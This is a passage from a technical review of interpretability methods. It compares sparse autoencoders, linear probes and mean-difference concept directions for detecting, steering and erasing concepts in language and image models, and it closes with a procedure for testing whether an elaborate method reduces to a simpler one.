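The causal editing test measures whether a method can change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers encode the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", learn which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and decode the result. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

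The table shows results for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features. The frozen decoder's directions are random samples from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
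| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score. The paper's headline numbers compare the SAE with whichever baseline did best on each score. The frozen-decoder baseline nearly ties it on probing, and the soft-frozen baseline nearly ties it on interpretability and editing.

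An edit that changes nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would never change the target fact and would always preserve the others. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's gain is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so the scores there may be close just because none of the edits did much.

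Each measure had 30 comparisons across all models, designs and baselines, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one feature and in 20 for editing. Training therefore often produces a detectable improvement, but the improvement is small on the scores that people have used as evidence of real features.

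The probing result can be explained by the mean difference, δ. Before the nonlinearity, the gap between the two classes' average values for a feature with encoder row w is exactly wᵀδ, so choosing the feature with the largest gap roughly means choosing the encoder row that best matches δ. With 73,728 random rows in 2,304 dimensions, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with δ, over four times the typical value for a single random row. A large dictionary therefore contains a passable probe for almost any concept by chance. The frozen decoder does better than expected by chance because its encoder is trained.

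The soft-frozen baseline is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the allowed range of any random starting point. They conclude that this SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions efficiently. As further support, they observed that after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, most directions had barely moved, yet explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

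However, a direction can still learn a lot within the limit. If r is the random start and f is a useful direction perpendicular to it, the vector 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed. Its cosine with f is 0.6, which is not a close match but is far more than chance would give. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and at that setting the editing score was 0.68.

The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method, and the data support that reading.

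### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: one with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, one that kept only the trained token embeddings, and the model before training. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

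A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that feature. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in smaller models. The SAEs also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and random models.

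A random network can have interpretable features because it preserves structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are the directions for different words. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z stays the same, so an SAE can still find its few active entries. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

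The features did differ. In random models, they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this range using the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is higher when more tokens share the activation. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too, but high entropy together with a good description is evidence of something the random models lacked.

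Heap and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that also point to a real difference between trained and random networks. In one, interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in chess models after training. So a network that has learned nothing can get a high average score, but other measurements can still reveal learning. The next question is whether features from trained models are useful in ways that a simpler method can't match.

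### Detecting concepts

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering language models, compared SAEs with mean differences. At detecting whether a text contained a concept, the mean difference had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the SAE 0.695. Some of the SAE features' automatically written labels described them badly. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to select the best feature for each concept, the SAE's AUROC rose to 0.917.

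Selecting features this way closes about 90% of the gap, so the dictionary usually contained a good detector even when the label pointed to the wrong feature. But this requires labelled examples, and anyone who has those can compute a mean difference without training an SAE. An SAE's main advantage is that it can suggest concepts before anyone has labelled examples of them, and a detection benchmark with concepts chosen in advance doesn't test that.

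Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with topics ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the original activations.

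Counting how often the SAE probe wins could be misleading, because someone who tries many SAEs will find one that wins by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAEs would help a practitioner who already has the other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

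The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, because a small set of meaningful features should be harder to overfit. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAEs also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because it responded mainly to the English words.

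Some of the SAE probes' apparent advantages disappeared when the baseline improved. The probes above used only the last token of each text. When SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens, their win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline probes still used only the last token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

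SAEs also helped expose problems in the datasets. On a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responded mostly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end with a period. On CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often did not match the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression could have exposed both problems.

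One result did favour the SAE. Three language models rechecked 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On that 25%, the single SAE feature matched the corrected labels considerably better than logistic regression did. A single existing feature has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes, unlike a probe with thousands of free weights. But this is one dataset out of 113, and both methods had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels.

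Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight but not statistically significant upward trend in probing performance. They acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve a linear probe only slightly.

### Steering with a feature

Steering with an SAE usually means setting one feature to a fixed value α and decoding the result. To avoid losing what the SAE failed to rebuild, researchers add the original error, h − ĥ, back to the output. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the chosen feature cancels, and the new activation is

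h + (α − z_j)d_j

where z_j is the feature's original value and d_j is its decoder column. If the feature was inactive, this is exactly ordinary steering with the vector d_j. If it was active, the edit is smaller by the amount already present. Comparing SAE steering with mean-difference steering is therefore mostly a comparison of two vectors and their strengths.

In *AxBench*, a language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The mean difference again beat the SAE, 0.239 to 0.165, but prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

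Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor feature labels made SAEs look worse than they are. To find better labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and features with little estimated effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features roughly matched the level *AxBench* had reported for LoRA fine-tuning on several sites, but prompting was still better.

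In one high-scoring example of steering, the model had an alcohol feature turned up. It correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The judge gave the answer 1.5 out of 2.

The reply's experiment doesn't compare SAEs with simple baselines on equal terms, although its full title says that SAEs can outperform them. The SAE scores are for new concepts such as "baseball" and "dinosaur", while the mean-difference and LoRA scores are for the concepts in *AxBench*. The new concepts may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Selecting the 50 best matches also favours concepts for which the SAE has a good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute mean differences for the Stack Exchange tags, which would have been a direct test. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

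The reply does provide good evidence that a feature's label matters. With *AxBench*'s original type of label, the reply's SAE results were largely consistent with the benchmark's low scores. With the new labels, the rating for including the concept came close to prompting's. Simpler wording alone would not explain this. Features also steered almost as well when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only by when they were active, without the filter for effects on the output. This is somewhat surprising, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering.

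The judge's scores are also uncertain. When the researchers amplified a feature for Spain, the model wrote code with a comment and a greeting in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero on whether it included the concept. Such mistakes could lower any method's scores, so they don't by themselves explain why SAEs trailed the mean difference.

### Removing a shortcut by deleting words

SAEs might be more useful for finding out what a classifier relies on and removing the parts it shouldn't use. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced a method for this called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It has four steps:

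1. Use integrated gradients to find the SAE features that most affect the classifier.
2. Have a person judge whether each feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features removed.

They tested SHIFT on the biographies of nurses and professors from the concept-erasure experiments. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier, a linear probe on Pythia-70M's averaged token activations, could succeed by learning gender. On test data where gender and profession were unrelated, the probe was 63% accurate. SHIFT and further training raised its accuracy to 93%, the same as for a probe trained on unbiased data.

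Other researchers later matched this result by deleting pronouns and titles such as "she", "his" and "Mr" from the biographies before training the probe. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data and, where they reported it, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession.

| Method | Layer of the probe | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on biased data | 4 | 63% | – |
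| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 4 | 88.5% | 76% |
| SHIFT, only 10 embedding features removed | 4 | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other features removed | 4 | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT with further training | 4 | 93% | – |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Deleting words did slightly better than SHIFT with further training when its probe was at layer 1, but worse when both methods used layer 4. The first comparison is fair for someone who wants an unbiased classifier, because they can choose any layer. It is less informative about which method better removes gender from a given layer.

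In the rows for partial removal, ten features at the embedding accounted for most of SHIFT's improvement, which may explain why the two methods perform alike. The model has not yet combined information from different words at this stage, so a feature can depend only on the token itself. If a feature responds only to "she", setting it to zero removes part of that word's vector and leaves every other word unchanged, which is close to deleting the word. SHIFT would reduce to word deletion if all the important features were of this kind. The other features also raised accuracy on their own, so the reduction isn't complete even on this dataset.

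The critics argued that the task is too easy to test SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method, and they noted that later studies had found promising results for similar methods on more complex datasets. A reply to their critique agreed that deleting words works as well as SHIFT here, but warned against assuming that SHIFT would still work where deletion fails. If SHIFT succeeded on the biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever deletion does. The reply counted the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and called for tests on other tasks.

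According to the same reply, SHIFT has an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. A researcher who deletes gendered words must already suspect that the classifier uses gender, whereas a list of influential features can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. The critics suggested harder tests, such as using SHIFT to build a better deception detector or to make a model less likely to flatter its users. A short list of words probably wouldn't solve either problem.

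## When does an elaborate method find something the mean difference misses?

An elaborate method can outperform the mean difference δ when the labels correlate with another concept, when activations vary much more in some directions than in others, when examples fall into several clusters, or when a concept spans more than one dimension. Often the better method is still fairly simple, such as a linear probe or a separate average for each cluster.

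### Correlated concepts

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether removing one concept from an image model damages others. They trained a small classifier on the final vector that a pretrained model computes for each image. On the CelebA face photographs, they trained it to tell men from women. For each of 39 other attributes, such as smiling or bald, they computed a concept vector from up to 500 photographs with the attribute and 500 without it. They then projected each concept vector out of the image vectors of photographs without that attribute, where ideally nothing should change. The collateral damage described in the first section is the accuracy that the classifier lost as a result.

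The table shows results for one model, DINOv2. The last two rows come from a skin cancer dataset with four kinds of image artefact, so those results are less certain.

| Measure | Mean difference | Linear SVM | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on faces (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Highest cosine with another attribute's vector | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy lost on faces (points) | 15.3 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
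| Detection on skin images (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy lost on skin images (points) | 9.0 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The damage probably occurs because many facial attributes correlate with gender. In an invented example, baldness raises the first entry of an activation by 1, and being a man raises the second by 4. Men make up 90% of the bald people and 30% of the others, so δ for baldness is (1, 2.4), which points mostly in the gender direction. Projecting out δ shrinks the gap between men and women to 38% of its original size.

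Now suppose each entry also has noise with variance 0.25. Gender varies a lot among both bald and non-bald people, so the Fisher discriminant puts little weight on it and is about (4, 0.9). Projecting out this vector leaves 98% of the gender gap but only 22% of the effect of baldness itself, compared with 92% after removing δ.

The real results don't show that the SVM removed the attributes this well. The test measured only side effects, because CelebA has no pairs of photographs showing the same face with and without an attribute. An edit that changes very little would also have few side effects, and projecting out a probe's weights may change very little, as in the biography experiments on concept erasure.

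A method's simplicity alone doesn't explain how much damage it does. AurA, which scores each entry separately, is about as simple as a mean difference, yet it did little damage on faces. Its concept vectors have high cosines with each other partly because their entries are never negative, so a high cosine doesn't always predict damage.

### The ranking on matched pairs

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested removal on ImageNet-W, which adds transparent text watermarks to photographs. Each watermarked image has a clean copy, so they could measure how much of the accuracy lost to the watermark was still missing after they projected out a concept vector. If accuracy fell from 100% to 50% and removal brought it back to 90%, a fifth of the loss would remain.

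Here, removing the mean difference eliminated more of the loss than removing the SVM's vector. With the SigLIP model and the watermark "husky" on pictures of cats, 11% of the loss remained with the mean difference and 39% with the SVM. For "church" on pictures of goldfish, the figures were 19% and 69%, even though the SVM detected that watermark much better, with an F1 score of 0.97 compared with 0.77 for the mean difference.

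Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that trained methods overfit to redundant features in such simple settings. A related explanation comes from the geometry of projection. The two items in a matched pair differ only in the watermark, so the average difference across pairs is close to the watermark's effect. As with INLP, projecting out a probe that isn't parallel to δ leaves part of that effect, however well the probe detects the watermark.

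The mean difference didn't work on every kind of clean data. For images with artificial noise or blur, at least 91% of the lost accuracy remained with either vector, although both detected the corruption perfectly. A principal component of the normalised pair differences removed the watermarks best, leaving 4% and 15% of the loss. However, it detected the watermarks poorly, with F1 scores just above 0.5, and made accuracy worse on the noisy and blurred images.

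### A signal shared by several concepts

A direction can also appear in the mean differences of many concepts at once. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied functional metacognition, their term for internal states that reflect things like whether the model is being tested or how capable it is. They wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each of six states. The prompts in each pair asked the same question but framed it differently, for example as safety-critical or as practice.

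In each of five language models, the first principal component of the six mean differences explained 68% to 97% of the variance. But when a separate logistic-regression probe was trained for each state, the cosine between any two probes was at most 0.25 and averaged below 0.06.

These results are compatible. Suppose two concepts have mean differences of (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the within-class variances of the three entries are 1, 1 and 1,000. The two mean differences have a cosine of 0.99. Dividing each entry by its variance gives probes of (1, 0, 0.01) and (0, 1, 0.01), which are almost exactly orthogonal. The division nearly removes the large, noisy third entry, which both concepts shift, and keeps the two entries that distinguish them.

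Li and colleagues interpret the dominant component as a signal that the prompt has been modified. This is doubtful because both prompts in each pair have an added framing, so such a signal should largely cancel in the mean difference. Standard PCA would also centre the six vectors first, which removes anything they share equally. The component could instead reflect formality, prompt length or one unusually long mean difference.

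Orthogonal probes are weak evidence that the six states are structurally independent, though Li and colleagues also argue that they confirm it. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal by chance, so a probe that has learned nothing would be nearly orthogonal to the others too. That seems to have happened in Llama 4 Scout, where the probe for the audience's expertise was right only 43% of the time, worse than guessing, and its cosine with each of the other five probes was 0.00. The comparison also used each state's most accurate layer, so some of the vectors came from different layers, where even the same concept may have a different direction.

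Their other experiments provide some evidence that the probes detect more than quirks of the training questions. Probes from the 14-billion-parameter model were 94% accurate on a new set of factual questions. However, the new prompts used the same framing templates, so the probes may have detected only the templates' wording.

The steering results are weaker. When Li and colleagues added all six directions at once, five of the six behaviours shifted as predicted in one model, which they take as evidence of independent control. But across all five models, 16 of 30 behaviours shifted as predicted, when 15 would be expected by chance. The probes may well represent separate states, but low cosines can't establish that. A more direct test would check whether the probe for perceived risk also responds to the framings for audience expertise.

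### Several clusters

A single mean difference can also fail when the concept changes different inputs in different ways. Suppose the data have two equally common clusters, and the concept raises an entry by 3 in one cluster but lowers it by 1 in the other. The mean difference is +1. Adding it moves the first cluster only a third of the way and the second in the wrong direction.

The method from Abdullaev and colleagues, which blends shifts between matched clusters, is designed for this situation. With one cluster per class, it is identical to steering by the mean difference. With more clusters, the steering vector depends on which clusters the activation is close to. In tests on seven language models, this outperformed adding a single mean difference by about 1 to 7 percentage points.

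They also compared the cluster method with Linear-AcT, which learns one linear map plus a shift for all activations. When they used the cluster method to steer Llama3-8B away from toxic text, a classifier rated 1.2% of the outputs as toxic, compared with 1.9% for Linear-AcT and 4.8% without steering. The steered model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. For image generation, 44 people compared pictures steered towards a style. They preferred the cluster method's pictures 79% of the time for a sketch style, but only 54% for a cyberpunk one.

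These comparisons suggest that adapting the shift to the input helps, but they don't show that the clusters correspond to real subtypes of a concept. Performance didn't rise steadily with the number of clusters. For two of the models, the published score matches the best score from a search over cluster numbers, so some of the gain over the mean difference may come from choosing the best of many settings.

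The gap was larger in image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) steered such models towards classes that the models had not been trained to generate on request. They used a recursive feature machine to learn a vector, which they added to the activations. This method fits a nonlinear predictor of the class, finds the directions in which the predictor's output changes most, gives those directions more weight and repeats the process.

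Wang and colleagues compared this learned vector with a mean difference on one ImageNet class, the kuvasz, a large white dog. A separate classifier recognised a kuvasz in 30.5% of the images generated with the learned vector and 6.2% of those generated with the mean difference. The mean difference also produced many similar dogs standing in profile, whereas the learned vector produced more varied poses. The average may mostly capture one common pose, but they did not test this. The kuvasz was the hardest of their four ImageNet classes, so the gap may differ for the others.

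Their own theory offers another explanation that doesn't involve clusters. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ, they prove that the ideal learned direction at noise level σ is

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ

This has the same form as the penalised linear probe in the section on when directions coincide, with σ² in place of the penalty λ. An ordinary ridge probe might therefore produce much of the same improvement, but the comparison included only the mean difference and the learned vector.

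In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), linear probes detected environmental, social and governance topics in sentences about companies more accurately than recursive feature machines did. This held for all three topics in all four language models. On social topics, the best probe was right 92.2% of the time and the best recursive feature machine 86.8%. Part of the advantage may come from how the methods combined layers, since the probe learned a weight for each layer while the recursive feature machine took a plain average. On governance, logistic regression on word frequencies, which uses no language model, was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best probe and 84.6% for the best recursive feature machine.

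These results don't contradict each other, because detecting topics in text and generating dogs are very different tasks. They show that a method's success in one setting is only weak evidence about whether its added complexity is necessary in another. The learned vectors can also be affected by confounded labels. Wang and colleagues note that 97% of the blond people in their face data were women, so a vector for "blond" can also encode gender.

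### Circles and other shapes

Some concepts have more than two values, and one direction can't represent them all. In 2024, Engels and colleagues described circular features in language models, and the days of the week are the best-known example. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each step forward is a rotation of about 51 degrees. Adding the same vector to every day can't produce that rotation. The average step is zero because seven steps lead back to the start, so the mean difference for "one day later" has no direction.

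A mean difference can still detect a single day. For Monday against the rest, δ points from the centre of the circle towards Monday, and Monday gets the highest score. But Tuesday and Sunday get the same score as each other, since both are one step from Monday. Separating all seven days takes two dimensions, so one mean difference is not enough, but the differences between the seven class means span exactly the plane of the circle.

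In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested how much such extra structure helps. They compared ten methods in four language models on six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method identified a region of activation space, such as a line, plane or curve, that should represent the concept. The researchers then drew points from the region and blended them into the model's activations. A good region for animals should make the model write about many different animals and nothing else.

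Steering with affine subspaces, which are flat regions that need not pass through the origin, was more reliable than steering with single directions. Most of the advantage came from the region's offset from the origin, not from the directions within it. For most of these methods, the offset was the average activation of examples with the concept. The test may also account for part of the gap. Its sampling formula draws positive and negative coefficients equally often, so for a single direction without an offset, half of the samples would point away from the concept.

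Curved regions were competitive with the best methods for days and years, the two concepts with a natural order. Appapogu and colleagues built these regions by fitting a smooth curve through the average activation for each value, so even this method starts from means. No method consistently beat prompting the model to write about the concept.

### The price of flexibility

A probe can use structure that δ ignores, but it can also more easily fit accidents of the sample. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message. They set aside ten topics for choosing a layer, repeatedly split the other 15 into two groups, and computed the cosine between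 the directions from the two groups. If the method is reproducible, the cosine should be close to 1.

The mean difference was more reproducible than a logistic-regression probe in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations. The confidence interval for the gap in reproducibility excluded zero in 17 of them. The table shows results for the smallest Gemma 4 model, using the last token of each message.

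| Language | Cosine between mean differences | Cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Hausa | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Yoruba | 0.11 | −0.02 |

Each direction came from only about 30 pairs, so many boundaries could fit the training examples. Said and colleagues also chose layers where mean differences agreed well and used the same penalty for every probe. A heavier penalty would have moved the probes towards δ, so the size of the gap depends on these choices.

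Two probes for the same concept can be nearly orthogonal when they come from different samples. This is another reason not to treat orthogonality between the metacognition probes as proof that they represent separate concepts.

A direction can be reproducible and still represent the wrong thing. In one model, the mean differences for Yoruba were most consistent at a layer where their cosine between groups was 0.94, but the direction at that layer also had a cosine of nearly 1 with a direction for message length. More data would only have made the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

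### Conditions that predict a gap

δ can miss something under each condition below, but each condition has a fairly simple remedy to try before a more elaborate method.

| Condition | What goes wrong with δ | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal covariance: noise along δ correlates with noise in other directions | It includes noise that a probe could cancel | A linear probe with a penalty |
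| Confounded labels: another concept tends to occur with the one of interest | It points partly towards the other concept | A mean difference within each group of the other concept |
| More than one mode: the concept shifts different clusters differently | The shifts partly cancel | A mean difference for each matched pair of clusters |
| More than one dimension: the concept has several values or forms a loop | One line can't separate or order the values | The differences between all the class means |

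In the baldness example, the mean difference is (1, 0) both among men and among women. Comparing people of the same gender therefore recovers baldness exactly, which even the Fisher discriminant didn't do. But this requires gender labels and both bald and non-bald people of at least one gender. If all the bald people were men and all the others women, no method could separate the two concepts using these examples alone.

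Unequal covariances don't always make an elaborate method better in practice. Abdullaev and colleagues tried to account for them by giving each cluster its own variances, but steering didn't improve, possibly because they had too few examples to estimate those variances well.

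## How can a researcher test whether a method reduces to a simpler one?

The easiest test is to write out the method's formula, simplify it algebraically, and see whether a mean difference, a probe or a principal component is left. If that doesn't settle the question, a researcher can compare the two methods' directions and scores. Similar scores alone are weak evidence that one method reduces to the other, so the researcher can then look for data on which the two should give different results.

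### A procedure in six steps

1. Write out the method and simplify it for two classes, a linear map and equal covariances.
2. Compare its direction with the simple one, using cosine similarity.
3. Run the simple method on the same data, at the same layer, with the same tuning budget.
4. Remove or freeze the elaborate method's parts one at a time.
5. Subtract what the simple method finds, and check whether the elaborate one still works.
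6. Plant artificial structure on which the two methods must disagree.

Researchers have used all of these checks, but usually one or two at a time. The order is inferred, with the easiest and most conclusive checks first. The word "inferred" also marks details below that don't come from a published test.

### Simplifying the formula

Each simplification in the first step removes something that an elaborate method might exploit. If the labels are 0 and 1, a covariance with the label is a multiple of the mean difference δ. If the map is linear, its gradient is the same at every input. If the classes have equal covariances, they differ only in their means.

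Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, provide an example. They studied whether a language model can notice that someone has added a steering vector v to its activations. If ordinary activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the steered activations have the same covariance and a mean shifted by αv. The best detector is then

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

where μ is the mean without steering. This is the Fisher discriminant with δ = αv, and if Σ is a multiple of the identity, it is just a projection onto v. Both reductions are conditional, and the derivation shows exactly which assumption each one needs.

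If the reduction is exact, the researcher only needs to check that the code returns the same vector up to rounding error and scale. If the formula needs an assumption, the researcher violates that assumption in step 6 (inferred).

### Comparing directions

The squares of a unit vector's d entries add up to 1, so for a random direction each square averages 1/d. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is therefore typically about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

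Two directions with a cosine far above that level are related, but they may not be interchangeable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to report when someone had added a mean-difference vector to its activations. They tested the model on vectors from other methods, all rescaled to the same length.

| Source of the vector | Cosine with the mean difference | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
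| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of k-means centroids | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The principal component was more than ten times closer to the mean difference than chance would predict, yet the model almost never noticed it.

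The 1/√d level can also be too low, because it is calculated as if all directions were equally likely. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated mean differences tend to lie mostly along the same few directions. Their expected squared cosine is roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the variance were spread evenly over only 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, a typical chance cosine would be 0.14. A researcher can get a safer reference level (inferred) by shuffling the labels separately for each method, recomputing both directions and repeating this many times.

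It also helps to know how well a method agrees with itself on new data. Suppose two separate samples of n contrast pairs each give an estimate of δ. The inner product of the estimates is about ‖δ‖², but the squared length of each is about ‖δ‖² + s/n, where s is the total variance of the pair differences. Their cosine is therefore about

1 / (1 + c/n), with c = s/‖δ‖²

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a study of concept directions in 29 language models, cites fits of this curve with c ≈ 3.3 for GPT-2 and c ≈ 49 for Gemma-2-2B. With 125 pairs per sample, these values predict cosines of 0.97 and 0.72. Henry split each set of 250 pairs in half and measured an average cosine of 0.970 between the halves for seven models and 0.760 for Gemma-2-2B. If two methods use different samples, a cosine of 0.75 between them is a real disagreement in most of these models but could be sampling error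 in Gemma. If they use the same sample, their sampling errors largely cancel, and an exact reduction still gives a cosine of 1.

### A fair rival

Any advantage in data, layer or tuning can look like an advantage of the method itself. The sparse autoencoder probes in an earlier section lost much of their lead once the baseline could also use every token. How a researcher splits the data matters too. Henry keeps both members of a contrast pair on the same side of the train-test split. The two texts are nearly identical, so a flexible probe could otherwise score well on one just because it was trained on the other.

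Henry also refits methods with 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 training pairs. With plenty of data, several methods may score close to 100%, so a tie is weak evidence that they are the same.

### Removing parts

A researcher can freeze or remove parts of a method to see which ones produce its score. The experiments with partly random sparse autoencoders and the separate tests of the two CCS losses both used this approach.

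However, removing one part at a time can miss the effect of parts that back each other up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Removing either node alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both destroys it. The components of an interpretability method could be redundant in the same way, so it is worth also removing them in pairs (inferred).

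### Subtracting the simple answer

If an elaborate method still works after a researcher projects δ out of the activations, it must be using something other than δ. But a method that fails after the projection doesn't necessarily reduce to δ. In the two-entry example from earlier sections, projecting out δ reduces the Fisher discriminant to chance, although the discriminant also uses the second entry to cancel noise.

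A method may still work after the estimated mean difference δ is removed only because the estimate was poor. Henry cites an experiment in which removing the estimated direction reduced a probe's AUROC on new examples from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, while in Gemma-2-2B it stayed at 0.95. The Gemma estimates agreed poorly with each other, so the edit probably missed much of the true mean difference.

A more informative version of this test subtracts the simple method's score instead of its direction. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to detect when a language model is predicting the next token badly. The simple method was the model's output confidence, the highest probability it gives to any token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the actual prediction error. Holding confidence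 and activation length constant reduced this to 0.289, and also holding output entropy constant reduced it to 0.211.

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal. Most, but not all, of what the probes detected was therefore available from the output. The same approach would distinguish the discriminant from δ in the two-entry example, because the second entry still helps to predict the class among examples with the same score along δ.

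### Planting a disagreement

Nobody knows the right answer on real data, so researchers can test a method on artificial structure that they know in advance. The "Banana" and "Shed" prompts that misled CCS are one example. Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial structure to show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features.

The following test (inferred) separates a mean difference, a probe and a principal component:

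1. Take real activations and assign the labels at random, so that no existing concept predicts them.
2. Choose two random directions at right angles, a and b.
3. Add a fixed multiple of a to every example labelled 1.
4. Add a random multiple of a + b to every example, whatever its label.

The mean difference points along a. A probe tilts away from b, because the amount of b in an activation indicates how much of its a component is noise. A principal component tilts towards b, because the noise lies along a + b. These are the same three directions as in the two-entry example, so the sign of the elaborate method's component along b shows which simple method it resembles. The planted parts must be large compared with the variation already in the activations, or the principal component will not reflect them.

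### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equivalence

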